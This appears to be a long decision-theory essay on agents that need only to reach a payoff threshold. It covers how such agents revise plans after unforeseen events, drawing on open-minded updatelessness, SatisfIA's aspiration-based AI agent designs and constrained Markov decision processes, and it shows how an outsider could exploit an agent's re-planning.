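Economists have tried to state the same idea as a condition on choices. Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later preferences to agree with its earlier plan. *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov, 2009) replaces it with Weak Dynamic Consistency, under which the agent changes its plan only when an unanticipated event changes how it sees the situation.

His example has two investments, L and R, and an investor who cares only about the total amount of money. R pays $10 in the second period if a coin toss lands heads and $10 in the third period if it lands tails, so it is a certain $10. L also pays a total of $10 whatever happens, but its payments depend on events further in the future. An investor with limited foresight does not see that L's payments balance out, so she prefers a sure $10 to L. One period later, she understands the whole arrangement and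 considers L as good as $10.

She has changed her opinion of L but not of R, because she understood R from the start. Ordinary dynamic consistency forbids this change, while the weak version permits it. Doubts about probabilities cannot explain her initial dislike of L, because L pays $10 in every possible state, and anyone who saw all the states would value it at $10 whatever probabilities they assigned to them.

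Kochov also proves that an agent must have perfect foresight if it is dynamically consistent, looks only at what lies ahead and has tastes that do not depend on how events turn out. Perfect foresight here means recognising every certain payoff as certain. Such an agent therefore needs a great deal of knowledge, as well as willpower, to be consistent. The theorem does not apply to resolute agents, because they do not look only at what lies ahead.

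Kochov's model does not contain threshold agents, but an agent with a threshold of 10 could easily reject L at first and accept it a period later, without any weakness of will. Applying the threshold is harder because Kochov's investor, who knows that her picture may be incomplete, uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a gamble can have several expected values. A threshold agent would need a further rule for which of these values must reach 10. Under the most cautious rule, which counts only the lowest value, it would reject gambles that an agent with a single distribution might accept.

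### Refusing every plan

An agent that expects surprises may not want to bind itself at all. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, describes Hal, whose mother will buy him a new smartphone in six months but wants his instructions today. The shop will have phones x, y and z.

Suppose first that Hal knows about all three phones but not what they will cost. He can give his mother a contingent plan, a list of instructions such as "buy x if it is the cheapest, and otherwise buy y". If the list is detailed enough, she will buy the phone he would have picked himself, whatever the prices. He then gains nothing by waiting, so he should not pay even a dollar to put off the choice. More uncertainty only makes the list longer, so uncertainty alone cannot make someone refuse every contingent plan, provided that any plan they can describe is available to them.

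If Hal has never heard of z, he cannot write an instruction to buy it. If he doesn't suspect that anything is missing, which Piermont calls naive unawareness, he will still be willing to commit. If he realises that there may be a phone he hasn't heard of, he is introspectively unaware. He then knows that any list he writes might leave out the best choice, so he may be willing to pay to wait. Piermont proves that a fully aware person will always accept some contingent plan, and that anyone who refuses them all must be introspectively unaware.

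Testing for this is awkward because asking Hal about z would make him aware of it. Piermont instead has Hal propose his own plan and state the least money he would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws an amount at random. If the amount is at least what Hal asked for, Hal receives it and the plan takes effect. Otherwise, he chooses later. If Hal would commit to some plan without payment, he has no reason to ask for money, so if he does ask, he is unwilling to commit without payment to any plan he can think of.

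A threshold agent would often fail this test even if it knew its picture was incomplete, although Piermont does not consider such agents. Hal waits because he might find something better. An agent with a threshold of 10 that can already describe a plan worth 14 does not need anything better. It is indifferent between committing and waiting, as long as waiting would still leave it with at least 10. It strictly prefers to wait only if none of the plans it can describe reaches the threshold and it expects to reach the threshold by waiting. Threshold agents are therefore more likely than maximisers to bind themselves early, and they have a greater need for a way to reopen the plan afterwards.

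Becoming aware of more can also make an agent less willing to commit. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother offers him a summer programming job under a contract that specifies C++ in one situation and Java in another. Haskell, a language Hal doesn't know about, would be better than Java for both of them. But if she mentions it, Hal may suspect there is a lot more he could learn and do on his own, and turn the job down. She may therefore not mention Haskell, even though including it would improve the contract.

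### New probabilities after a discovery

Once an agent has reopened its plan, it needs probabilities for a larger set of possibilities. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, partly determines these by requiring the old probabilities to keep their ratios to one another.

Suppose the operator replaces the coin with a wheel that pays 16 on red, 10 on blue and nothing on green. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the wheel is worth 11, which is above the threshold of 10. Then the agent realises that the operator might stop the wheel by hand and declare the spin void. It gives this outcome a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other three must share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 5 to 3 to 2.

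| Outcome | Payoff | Before the discovery | Ratios kept | Ratios changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Blue | 10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Green | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Operator stops the wheel | *v* | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected value | | 11 | 8.8 + 0.2*v* | 7.2 + 0.2*v* |

If the old outcomes keep their relative probabilities, the wheel still passes as long as a void spin is worth at least 6 to the agent. In general, if the new outcome has probability *q* and value *v*, a gamble that was worth *E* is now worth (1 − *q*)*E* + *qv*.

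This formula implies that a discovery can give a threshold agent a reason to reopen its choice even when it does not change which option is better, a consequence missing from the literature on reverse Bayesianism. Suppose a second wheel is worth 14, and the operator is equally likely to stop either wheel and pay nothing. The first wheel's value falls to 8.8 and the second's to 11.2. The second wheel is still better, so an agent that chose it for its higher value has no reason to reconsider. A threshold agent was indifferent between the two and may have chosen the first, which now falls below its threshold.

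Steele and Stefánsson object that a discovery may be evidence about the possibilities the agent already had in mind. Macé, Clifton and Kollin report the objection in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) and credit Mahtani with a similar one. In the wheel example, an operator who can stop the wheel by hand can perhaps also slow it down, and he has an obvious motive to steer it away from red. The agent might then reasonably reduce red by more than its share and raise green, as in the last column. A void spin would now have to be worth 14 for the wheel to pass. The objection seems right for discoveries of this kind, but reverse Bayesianism remains a sensible starting point when the new possibility, such as a power cut, has nothing to do with the old ones.

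Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the approach to an agent that expects to make discoveries over many periods. The agent allows for an outcome meaning "none of the above" and plans using an estimate of what it will want later. It is dynamically consistent looking forward but not necessarily looking back. When its awareness grows, it may change course while still holding that its original plan was right given what it was aware of at the time. A threshold agent could use such estimates to assign a value to unknown outcomes, but that value would partly reflect its attitude to the unknown, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about whether a plan passes.

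### Open-minded and closed-minded agents

The agent could use its new probabilities to assess only what still lies ahead, or to reconsider what it should have decided originally. Macé and colleagues favour reconsidering the original decision. They write about updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, whatever they have observed since. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant.

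A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and stays committed to its current plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but a newly discovered rule may forbid the action it planned, leaving the agent without guidance. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could be open-minded only in those cases, or follow the policy closest to its plan that it still can.

Each time an open-minded agent becomes aware of something new, it replaces its prior, the probabilities it started from, with the one it now thinks it should have had, given everything it has become aware of. An *ex-ante optimal* open-minded updateless agent then follows the policy that would have been best by that revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

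An agent that updates in the ordinary way drops heads from its calculations when it sees a coin land tails. An open-minded agent that sees tails and makes a discovery at the same moment lets the discovery change its prior but still includes heads in its calculations.

A small version of a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging illustrates the contrast. An operator flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent has 10 and the operator asks it to hand over 4. If it lands heads, the operator pays the agent 16 if he predicts that it would have handed over the 4 after tails, and 4 otherwise. His predictions are always correct. The expected value of handing over the 4 is therefore ½ × 16 + ½ × 6 = 11, and the expected value of refusing is ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7. The agent adopts the policy of handing over the 4, and the coin lands tails.

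The agent then realises that some operators make no predictions and pay everyone 4 on heads. Both kinds of operator ask for the 4 after tails, so the agent cannot tell from the request which kind it is facing. Let *f* be the probability that the agent now thinks it should have assigned to the second kind. The willing policy is then worth 11 − 6*f*, and the unwilling one is still worth 7.

| Agent | What it considers after tails | If *f* is 1/10 | If *f* is 3/4 |
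|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | keeping 10 or being left with 6 | refuses | refuses |
| Closed-minded | its original policy | hands over the 4 | hands over the 4 |
| Open-minded, choosing the best policy | 11 − 6*f* against 7 | hands over the 4 | refuses |
| Open-minded, with a threshold of 10 | whether either policy reaches 10 | hands over the 4 | finds neither acceptable |

The last row extends the definition, which Macé and colleagues give only for agents that choose the best policy. Such an agent hands over the 4 as long as *f* is below two thirds. The threshold agent has an acceptable policy only while *f* is at most one sixth. Above one sixth, it can see that its old commitment was unacceptable from the start, but the threshold rule doesn't provide a replacement.

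The result depends on *f*, and Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose it. Their simplest suggestion, which they call unrealistic, is to treat the possibilities as equally likely, so *f* would be one half in this example. An agent could also give more weight to simpler hypotheses, or ask what processes would produce each kind of operator. They want agents to be able to revise these principles too, though they admit that reasonable principles may not exist.

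Macé and colleagues also accept that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to close its mind permanently. Reopening plans takes computation, and the agent may fear that later reflection will give it beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. Other agents may also respond differently to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken to show that opponents can exploit openness, but they still prefer the open-minded agent.

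### Demski's defence and the critics

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent that never revises its prior may be unable to learn. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to choose the policy that looks best by its prior. In Demski's first example, a being called Omega tosses a coin once. It lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week from then on. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid after tails. The standard updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel, by the hundredth week, that they are throwing money away for the sake of a world that never existed.

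A commenter under Demski's post objected that the repeated request is no different from a single request for a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly those who already agree with him. He relies more on another example, Lizard World, in which an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it will live on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. An updateless agent that finds itself on Earth will still act to please the lizards. Agents need to begin with many hypotheses to learn, and Demski thinks some will be as odd as this one. When another commenter suggested that opposite hypotheses might cancel out, Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he still expected it to affect many situations.

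One remedy Demski considers is Eventual Learning. The agent remains updateless, but the beliefs it treats as its prior follow its actual beliefs after a delay. If the delay is 20 weeks, the agent pays Omega for about 20 weeks and then stops, because its prior now includes the tails result. Demski does not claim that rationality requires this. Macé and colleagues propose changing the prior only in response to new possibilities or new principles for setting priors. Under Eventual Learning, by contrast, a commitment can expire without anything unforeseen happening, so an agent can give in to a temptation it had planned to resist just by waiting out the delay.

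Demski argues more generally that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. He imagines designers who know exactly what an AI system should value but cannot tell which of two priors represents their own beliefs. They would want the system to find out which one does and act on it. He thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, so they should be willing to revise them too.

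One commenter replied that a fixed policy can handle this. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs the agent $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The policy "do the calculation, then open the right envelope" already looks best at the start, so the agent never has to change its prior. Like Hal's list of prices, the policy covers a question that the agent could state in advance. Demski answered that this fails when a hypothesis gives the agent a stake in what happens in other possible worlds, as the lizard hypothesis does, because evidence about its own world then doesn't settle what it should do.

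Another objection is that an agent that revises its prior will want to turn itself into one that does not. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would choose to remain as they are. That reply is now weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

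The most persistent critic in the comments argued that an agent that revises its prior is not updateless and so loses the strategic advantages of commitment. Demski suggested a compromise in which the agent accepts Omega's offer some of the time and so keeps part of the benefit. The critic replied that an agent can split a series of decisions this way, but in any single decision it has to choose between learning and commitment.

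In the small mugging, when *f* is three quarters, the open-minded agent refuses to hand over the 4. If the operator predicts, he foresees this and pays only 4 on heads, so the agent averages 7, compared with 11 for a closed-minded agent. If he pays everyone the same, the open-minded agent still averages 7, but the closed-minded one averages only 5. The open-minded agent therefore loses 4 in the first case and gains 2 in the second by being able to revoke the commitment. Because the second case is three times as likely, it comes out ahead by half a unit on average. The critic is right that a revocable commitment gives up value against an operator who predicts, but whether it gives up value overall depends on how likely such operators are, which the closed-minded agent refuses to reconsider.

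The open-minded rule gives some protection against convenient discoveries. If the agent sets *f* at one in a hundred, its original policy is still worth 10.94, and it has to hand over the 4. But the agent sets *f* after it has seen tails, when it already knows that a high enough value of *f* will let it keep its money.

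## The case for carrying forward a running target instead of a plan

An agent could remember how much it still has to achieve and work out its actions as it goes, instead of following a plan. If one action becomes impossible, the agent can take any other that still delivers the required amount.

The main design of this kind comes from SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that pursue goals without maximising anything. Heitzig (2024) collects the project's results in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series of posts, some written with colleagues. The designers worry that an AI system that maximises a slightly wrong objective may take extreme and harmful actions. In their simplest version, the agent instead has a fixed target, which they call an aspiration, for some total, such as the number of apples it brings home. It tries to make the expected value of that total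 equal the target. They do not discuss threshold agents whose plans have failed, so applying the design to such agents extends their work.

### How the target moves from step to step

Before acting, the agent uses its model of the task to compute the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach from each state. It works backwards from the end and computes the same range for each action. It then repeats five steps until the task is over:

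1. It gives each available action a target, which is its current target if the action can deliver that, and otherwise the nearest value the action can deliver.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the state that follows.
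5. It works out how far up the action's range the action's target lies, and gives the new state a target equally far up that state's own range.

Suppose an action has a target of 10 and gives no immediate reward. It is equally likely to lead to a rich branch, which can deliver anything from 10 to 20, or a poor branch, which can deliver anything from 0 to 8. On average, the action can deliver as little as ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and as much as ½ × 20 + ½ × 8 = 14. The target of 10 is 5/9 of the way from 5 to 14, so each branch gets a target 5/9 of the way up its own range. That is 10 + 5/9 × 10, or about 15.56, for the rich branch and 5/9 × 8, or about 4.44, for the poor branch. These average 10, the original target.

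The average matches the target because each end of the action's range is an average of the corresponding ends of the branches' ranges. The designers use this to prove that the expected total equals the original target if the model predicts the transitions correctly and the target was within reach at the start. Their proof covers models with finitely many states in which the agent never returns to a state it has left.

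An agent that updates its target by subtracting what it has already received can miss the target on average, though this may seem simpler than using relative positions. The designers give the example of an agent that has a target of 10 and is equally likely to receive 15 at once or to end up with 10 in all. If it receives 15, its remaining target is −5, which it cannot get. It averages 12.5, because subtraction gives it no reason to aim below 10 in the other case. Relative positions avoid the problem by never giving a state a target outside the range achievable from it.

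An agent in the poor branch settles for 4.44 on average even though it could get 8. Like a resolute agent, it takes into account what it might have received elsewhere, so the design violates separability. Two agents with the same options will act differently if they carry different targets. But the agent doesn't need to remember what it would have received in the other branches, which Machina's method requires, because its target already reflects this.

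### What the target leaves open

In the designers' example, an agent has a target of 2.5 apples. The market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs. If it walks, it is certain to reach the market, so it can get an expected 3 to 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, so the expected number is 2 to 4. If it stays at home, it gets none.

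If the agent considers walking and staying at home, it sets a target of 3 apples for walking and walks with a probability of 5/6. If it considers public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because 2.5 is within public transport's range, a quarter of the way up. If it then reaches the market, it aims for 3.75 apples and buys the second pack a quarter of the time. Both approaches average 2.5 apples.

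The agent can therefore meet its target in many ways, and the designers want it to use this freedom to choose safer actions. The target alone offers little protection, because an agent could also meet it by randomising once at the start and then either maximising or minimising throughout. For example, an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

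Simple safety criteria did not solve this problem. In another example, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. The designers tried two criteria meant to discourage extreme actions. The agent harvested the maximum on the first two days under one criterion, and under the other it did nothing for four days and harvested the maximum on the last two. The designers blame this on the criteria covering only one step ahead. Procrastination also leaves the agent more vulnerable to unforeseen events, because if it must harvest the maximum on its last two days, it can't make up for anything that goes wrong then.

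### Exact targets and minimum thresholds

The designers chose an exact target because an agent that wants *at least* a certain amount could still maximise, which was also Armstrong's objection to satisficers. An exact target does not allow this, because overshooting also counts as failure.

It also makes carrying the target forward more important. Suppose a coin toss pays 12 on heads and gives the agent a choice between 8 and 10 on tails. An agent aiming for an average of exactly 10 has to plan on taking the 8, because ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10. If it still aims for 10 after tails, it takes the 10 instead, which raises the average to 11. A threshold agent reverses its choice only if it breaks a tie badly, but the exact-target agent makes a full Allais-type reversal, strictly preferring one option before the toss and the other after it. Carrying the target forward prevents this. Before the toss,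 10 is at the bottom of the range of averages the agent can reach, so after tails its target becomes 8, the bottom of the range there.

The example also shows the drawback of aiming for an exact total. The agent takes 8 when it could have had 10 without giving anything up. This makes sense for apples if a household cannot use any more, and the designers stress that a higher total need not be better. It makes much less sense for money, because a threshold agent whose payoffs are valuable has no reason to throw any of them away.

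The designers also allow a target interval, partly because hitting an exact value requires unusually precise behaviour. The agent must then keep its expected total within the interval. Aiming for "at least the threshold" is the special case where the interval runs from the threshold to the highest total the agent can reach.

### Several criteria at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to goals that involve several quantities. An agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Or it might have to keep the probability of a good event above one level and that of a bad event below another. The set of acceptable results must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

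With several quantities, the range each state can deliver becomes a many-sided region that is hard to compute. The agent instead uses a simpler region inside it, which for two quantities is a triangle. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy, a fixed way of acting that the agent worked out beforehand. To pass its target region to the next state, the agent shifts a copy into that state's simpler region and shrinks it if necessary to fit.

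Dima and colleagues prove that, given suitable reference policies, this procedure meets any goal within reach at the start, and that such policies always exist. They could not prove how long it takes to find them. In random test environments with two actions and two possible successors at each step, the length of the search seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. These experiments measured only the length of the search, so they don't show how well the agent copes with a wrong model.

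Dima and colleagues note that shrinking can give a threshold agent an upper limit, even if its goal was originally just "at least" some amount. In the original coin example, after registering the 8, the agent can keep it on tails or pay the fee and end up with 10. Its total will therefore average between 14 and 15, and with a threshold of 10, all of that range is acceptable.

| What the agent carries past the toss | What it needs after tails | How often it pays the fee |
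|---|---|---|
| The original threshold, applied afresh | at least 10 | always |
| An exact target of 14.5 | exactly 9 | half the time |
| An interval, passed down by relative position | 8 to 10 | half the time |
| An interval, shifted and shrunk | 8.5 to 9.5 | between a quarter and three quarters of the time |

With the interval of 8 to 10, keeping the 8 would meet the goal, but the agent still pays half the time because the basic procedure balances its choice around the middle of the interval. With the shifted interval, neither keeping the 8 nor paying for the 12 is acceptable by itself, so the agent has to randomise between them. With a running target, then, the agent no longer has to pay after tails, but it can still waste the fee. A carried-forward threshold would set only a minimum, the amount the agent must still get after tails for the whole plan to reach 10 on average, and no upper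 limit.

### Learning the ranges by trial and error

The planning version needs a model to compute its ranges. Earlier in the project, the designers tried to have agents learn the necessary values by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. They tested these agents on repeated choices between options with noisy payoffs and in small grid worlds.

They tested passing the target down by relative position, subtracting from it what the agent had received, and mixtures of the two. They gave each version ten targets and measured how far its average results were from them. Versions that relied mainly on subtraction came closer, even though subtraction lacks the theoretical guarantee.

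The designers' explanation is that an ordinary reinforcement learner can badly misjudge how good its actions are and still choose the best one, as long as it ranks them correctly. An agent that uses relative positions, however, needs accurate figures for both ends of each range. An agent that uses subtraction can also recover from some errors, because it notices when it has received too much and can stop collecting.

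In a later variant, the agent learned its upper and lower estimates separately. After 100,000 training steps, its behaviour had settled, but it still underestimated what it could achieve. After a million steps, relative positions worked as well as subtraction in the repeated choices and in a boat-racing grid world, but the variant did poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit. The designers moved to planning because most of their difficulties came from the learning algorithms. Based on preliminary results, Dima and colleagues still consider learning viable for a single quantity.

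### When the model is wrong

These experiments suggest that a running target is sensitive to errors in the ranges, and the rich and poor branches show how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent enters the poor branch with a target of 4.44 and discovers that the branch's range is −5 to 2, not 0 to 8. The procedure fails at step 2 because no action has a target as high as 4.44. The natural repair is to cut the target to 2, the nearest achievable value. If the agent instead recomputes the range and keeps the relative position of 5/9, its target becomes −1.11.

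| Case | Target in the rich branch | Target in the poor branch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | 15.56 | 4.44 | 10 |
| Error found on arrival, target cut | 15.56 | 2 | 8.78 |
| Error found on arrival, relative position kept | 15.56 | −1.11 | 7.22 |
| Error known before acting | 18.82 | 1.18 | 10 |

As the last row shows, the original target could still be met. An agent that had known the true range would have set a higher target in the rich branch to make up for the poor one. An agent that learns the range only when it reaches the poor branch can no longer do this. The passed-down targets depend on each other, so an error about one branch can make the target in another branch wrong too.

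An agent that is wrong about the probabilities does not even get a warning. If the rich branch has a probability of one tenth instead of one half, the agent can meet both of its targets and still average only 5.56. The plan based on a biased coin failed in the same way.

The running target does much better when an action becomes unavailable. Suppose an agent in the poor branch intended to randomise between options worth 0 and 8, but the option worth 8 is no longer available and the best remaining one is worth 6. An ex-ante plan that named the option worth 8 would give the agent no usable instruction. With a running target of 4.44, the agent can choose the better option about 74 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent and keep its overall average at 10.

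An unmodelled state is harder to handle. Suppose the operator does something unforeseen that leads to a third branch. The agent computed no range for this branch, so step 5 gives it no target. It could compute a range on the spot and apply the old relative position of 5/9, but it calculated 5/9 to balance only the rich and poor branches.

A better answer may be to set the new branch's target so that the overall average stays at 10, though the designers do not propose this. The rich and poor branches average 10. If the new branch takes its probability from both in proportion, as reverse Bayesianism requires, it must also deliver 10, however likely it is. If it has a probability of one tenth and can deliver at most 6, the overall average can be at most 9.6. If the discovery also makes the poor branch more likely relative to the rich one, the old branches no longer average 10, and the new branch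 has to make up the difference.

So a running target can give the agent some guidance even where its model has a gap, while an ex-ante plan can't unless it contains a suitable instruction. But the agent still has to know what its new options are worth. If the operator offers a share in his business, the agent may know that it needs 10 but not whether the share would provide it.

The designers accept that no real agent will have a perfect model, but they assume a good enough one so that they can study decision-making before dealing with learning. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model might favour actions that give it more information. This would help an agent that is unsure how much a branch can deliver, but it is less clear what an agent should look for if it has never conceived of the branch.

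Accepting the nearest value within reach is also risky, because the new estimate of what is within reach may be wrong too. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that instead keeps the agent exploring when no action reaches a satisfaction level. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to that level. If every action falls short, rarely tried actions have the smallest penalties, so the agent keeps trying different ones. If an action exceeds the level, repeated use raises its score and the agent sticks with it. Under this rule, an agent stuck with an unreachable target of 4.44 would keep searching. It might find an option that its model had missed, but it might also search forever, so the paper also examines adjusting the level in response to observations.

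*Outlook: dealing with complexity* sketches some of the project's own extensions. It proposes dividing a task into levels, with higher-level decisions setting subtasks for the lower levels, which resembles Bratman's partial plans. The post is a short teaser that the designers intend to replace with fuller ones, and it has no results on incomplete models.

Heitzig's more recent work instead proposes an AI system that tries to increase people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals (Heitzig and Potham, 2025, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*). The system maximises "softly", making better actions more likely without always choosing the best one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops this objective further. Both papers still assume that the system plans with a given model of the world, and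 the 2026 version again requires finitely many states and no cycles.

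## Whether forced re-planning lets the threshold be gamed again

A running target tracks how much an agent still needs. SatisfIA's agents aim for an exact amount or stay within a range, whereas a threshold agent has only a minimum. When its plan fails, a threshold agent must choose which minimum to apply to the remaining options, and someone who knows how it chooses may be able to steer it into a bad deal.

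Suppose the agent has registered the 8, the coin has landed tails and the 8 is no longer available. The agent could use a fresh threshold, applying the original 10 again to whatever lies ahead. Or it could use a carried-forward threshold, the amount the tails branch must still yield for the whole plan to average 10.

### The carried-forward threshold

Let *t* be the overall threshold, *p* the probability of the branch the agent is now in, and *G* the average value of the other branches. If the current branch delivers *x*, the plan as a whole averages *px* + (1 − *p*)*G*. This has to be at least *t*, so

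*x* ≥ (*t* − (1 − *p*)*G*)/*p*

In the coin example, *t* is 10, *p* is one half and *G* is 20, so the carried-forward threshold is 0. The agent could leave with nothing after tails, and the plan would still average 10.

| Probability of the branch | Threshold if the other branches average 20 | Threshold if the other branches average 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | −80 | 28 |
| 0.01 | −980 | 208 |

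The numbers grow quickly because the formula multiplies the other branches' surplus, *G* − *t*, by the odds against the current branch. At a probability of 0.01, those odds are 99 to 1, so a surplus of 10 elsewhere allows a shortfall of 990 here. If the other branches fall short of the threshold, a rare branch has to make up for all of them, so it must exceed the threshold by their shortfall multiplied by the same odds.

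The formula gives no threshold for an event to which the agent assigned no probability. The agent can choose a probability afterwards, but the threshold depends heavily on the choice. Suppose the operator calls off the toss, which the agent had never considered. The original branches average 14, and they still do if the agent keeps their probabilities in the same ratios. The agent then needs at least 6 from the cancelled game if it gives the cancellation a probability of one half, −26 if it chooses one tenth, and −386 if it chooses one hundredth. The more improbable the agent judges the event to have been, the less it has to demand, so an outsider who wants it to accept a bad deal has a reason to first do something it will judge very improbable.

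### Haviv's example

Operations researchers have studied a similar problem in constrained Markov decision processes, which model repeated choices with uncertain outcomes. In these models, a decision maker maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. A threshold agent resembles a decision maker with a limit and nothing to maximise. None of the research on these models discusses threshold agents, so the comparisons here go beyond that work.

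Most step-by-step planning methods rely on Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any point the plan leads to. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this principle can fail when a plan must keep an average within a limit. Chong, Miller and Adaska described his example and proposed a way to resolve it in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

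The process starts at a point x, and the decision maker wants it to spend, on average, no more than 0.125 of its time in bad states. With probability 0.5, the process moves to a region with no reward, where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to a point y, where the decision maker chooses between two actions. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 a step and action b to one that pays $20 a step, with 0.1 of the time in bad states.

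A decision maker who plans from x has to choose a at y, because b would bring the average to ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15, above the limit of 0.125. But one who started at y would choose b, which has twice the payoff and is within the limit. The optimal plan therefore requires an action at y that the decision maker would reject if the problem began there.

Chong and colleagues answer that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a problem with a different limit. The poor region uses 0.1 of the overall limit of 0.125, which leaves 0.025 for y. Since the process reaches y only half the time, the limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and b exceeds it. They call this adjustment "residual slackness" and prove a general version for any later point that the plan has a nonzero probability of reaching. Their expression can be rearranged into the formula for the carried-forward threshold, with a ceiling on harm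 instead of a floor on value.

Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept this answer. Once the process is at y, it can no longer enter the poor region, yet that region is the only reason to reject b. Anyone who thinks only what can still happen should count will object, as critics of resolute choice do. A threshold agent faces the same objection if it accepts getting nothing after tails because it would have got 20 after heads.

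Haviv's example depends on the process ending up in one of several regions that it cannot leave. According to *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023), this structure occurs whenever a system has to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region, so the conflict can arise in reinforcement learning with safety limits.

### Squander or save

In Haviv's example, carrying the limit forward makes it stricter. It can also make the limit uselessly loose, as in Chong and colleagues' "squander or save" example. A person has a very small chance of winning a lottery and wants to be broke at most 0.3 of the time, on average. If they lose, they can buy a yacht, which would leave them broke 0.4 of the time, or go without. If they win, they can squander the money or save it.

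Losing is almost certain, so the person can't plan on the yacht. Going without it leaves them broke only 0.2 of the time, which is 0.1 below the limit. The formula multiplies this unused 0.1 by the odds against winning and adds the result to the limit for the winning branch. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, that limit becomes 10.2, which rules nothing out because the proportion of time spent broke cannot exceed 1. The best plan is therefore to squander the winnings, which meets the overall limit only because a win is too rare to push the average above it.

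Chow and Pavone (2015) work through a version with a one-in-ten chance of winning in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. They treat the limit as a quantity, called "risk-to-go", that the decision maker carries forward and updates.

| | Enjoyment | Risk of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 0.4 |
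| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

They conclude that the best plan is to save either way, for an average enjoyment of 12. But by their figures, squandering only after a win is better. It gives an average enjoyment of 14, and its average risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 is within the limit of 0.3. By their own standard, the person should still go bankrupt on purpose after winning, so their method does not remove the problem that Chong and colleagues identified.

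### Gaming the agent after its plan breaks

The coin example has similar slack. Suppose an outsider removes the 8 after tails and takes over the desk where players collect the 12. She has to leave one free way to collect it, but she can add others that carry a fee and list them first. The agent takes the first acceptable option on the list, as it did when it registered the 8. An agent that maximised expected value would collect the 12 for free, so any fee the threshold agent pays is avoidable.

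| What the agent applies after the break | Least it will settle for | Highest fee it may pay for the 12 | Average with the 20 on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh threshold | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Closest fit, with the planned 8 as a minimum | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Carried-forward threshold | 0 | 12 | 10 |

A resolute agent would have taken the 8 while it was available and paid nothing. The outsider can make the agent choose again just by removing the 8, and under a fresh threshold the agent may then pay the same fee of 2 that its commitment was supposed to prevent. So re-planning does let the threshold be gamed again, and an outsider can create the opportunity deliberately.

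The carried-forward threshold increases the possible loss. The agent no longer has a reason to insist on 10 after tails, but it also no longer has a reason to refuse a fee of 12. The closest-fit rule lies between the two if the agent treats the planned 8 as a minimum. If the agent instead looks for the payoff nearest to 8, it will pay 4 even when the free option is listed first, because 12 is further from 8.

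A fresh threshold has its own weakness if the outsider can close the free route. Suppose she asks 3 for the 12, and the agent's only alternative is to leave with nothing. Paying would leave the agent with 9. Both 9 and 0 fall short of the fresh threshold of 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 9. The 9 easily meets a carried-forward threshold, but so does leaving with nothing.

### Whether past gains and payments count

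The agent also has to decide whether its threshold applies to its final total or only to what is still to come. Suppose the operator paid it 6 for taking part. If the agent counts this money, it needs only 4 more to reach a new threshold of 10, so it may pay the outsider up to 8 for the 12. If it ignores the money, it still needs 10 and will pay at most 2.

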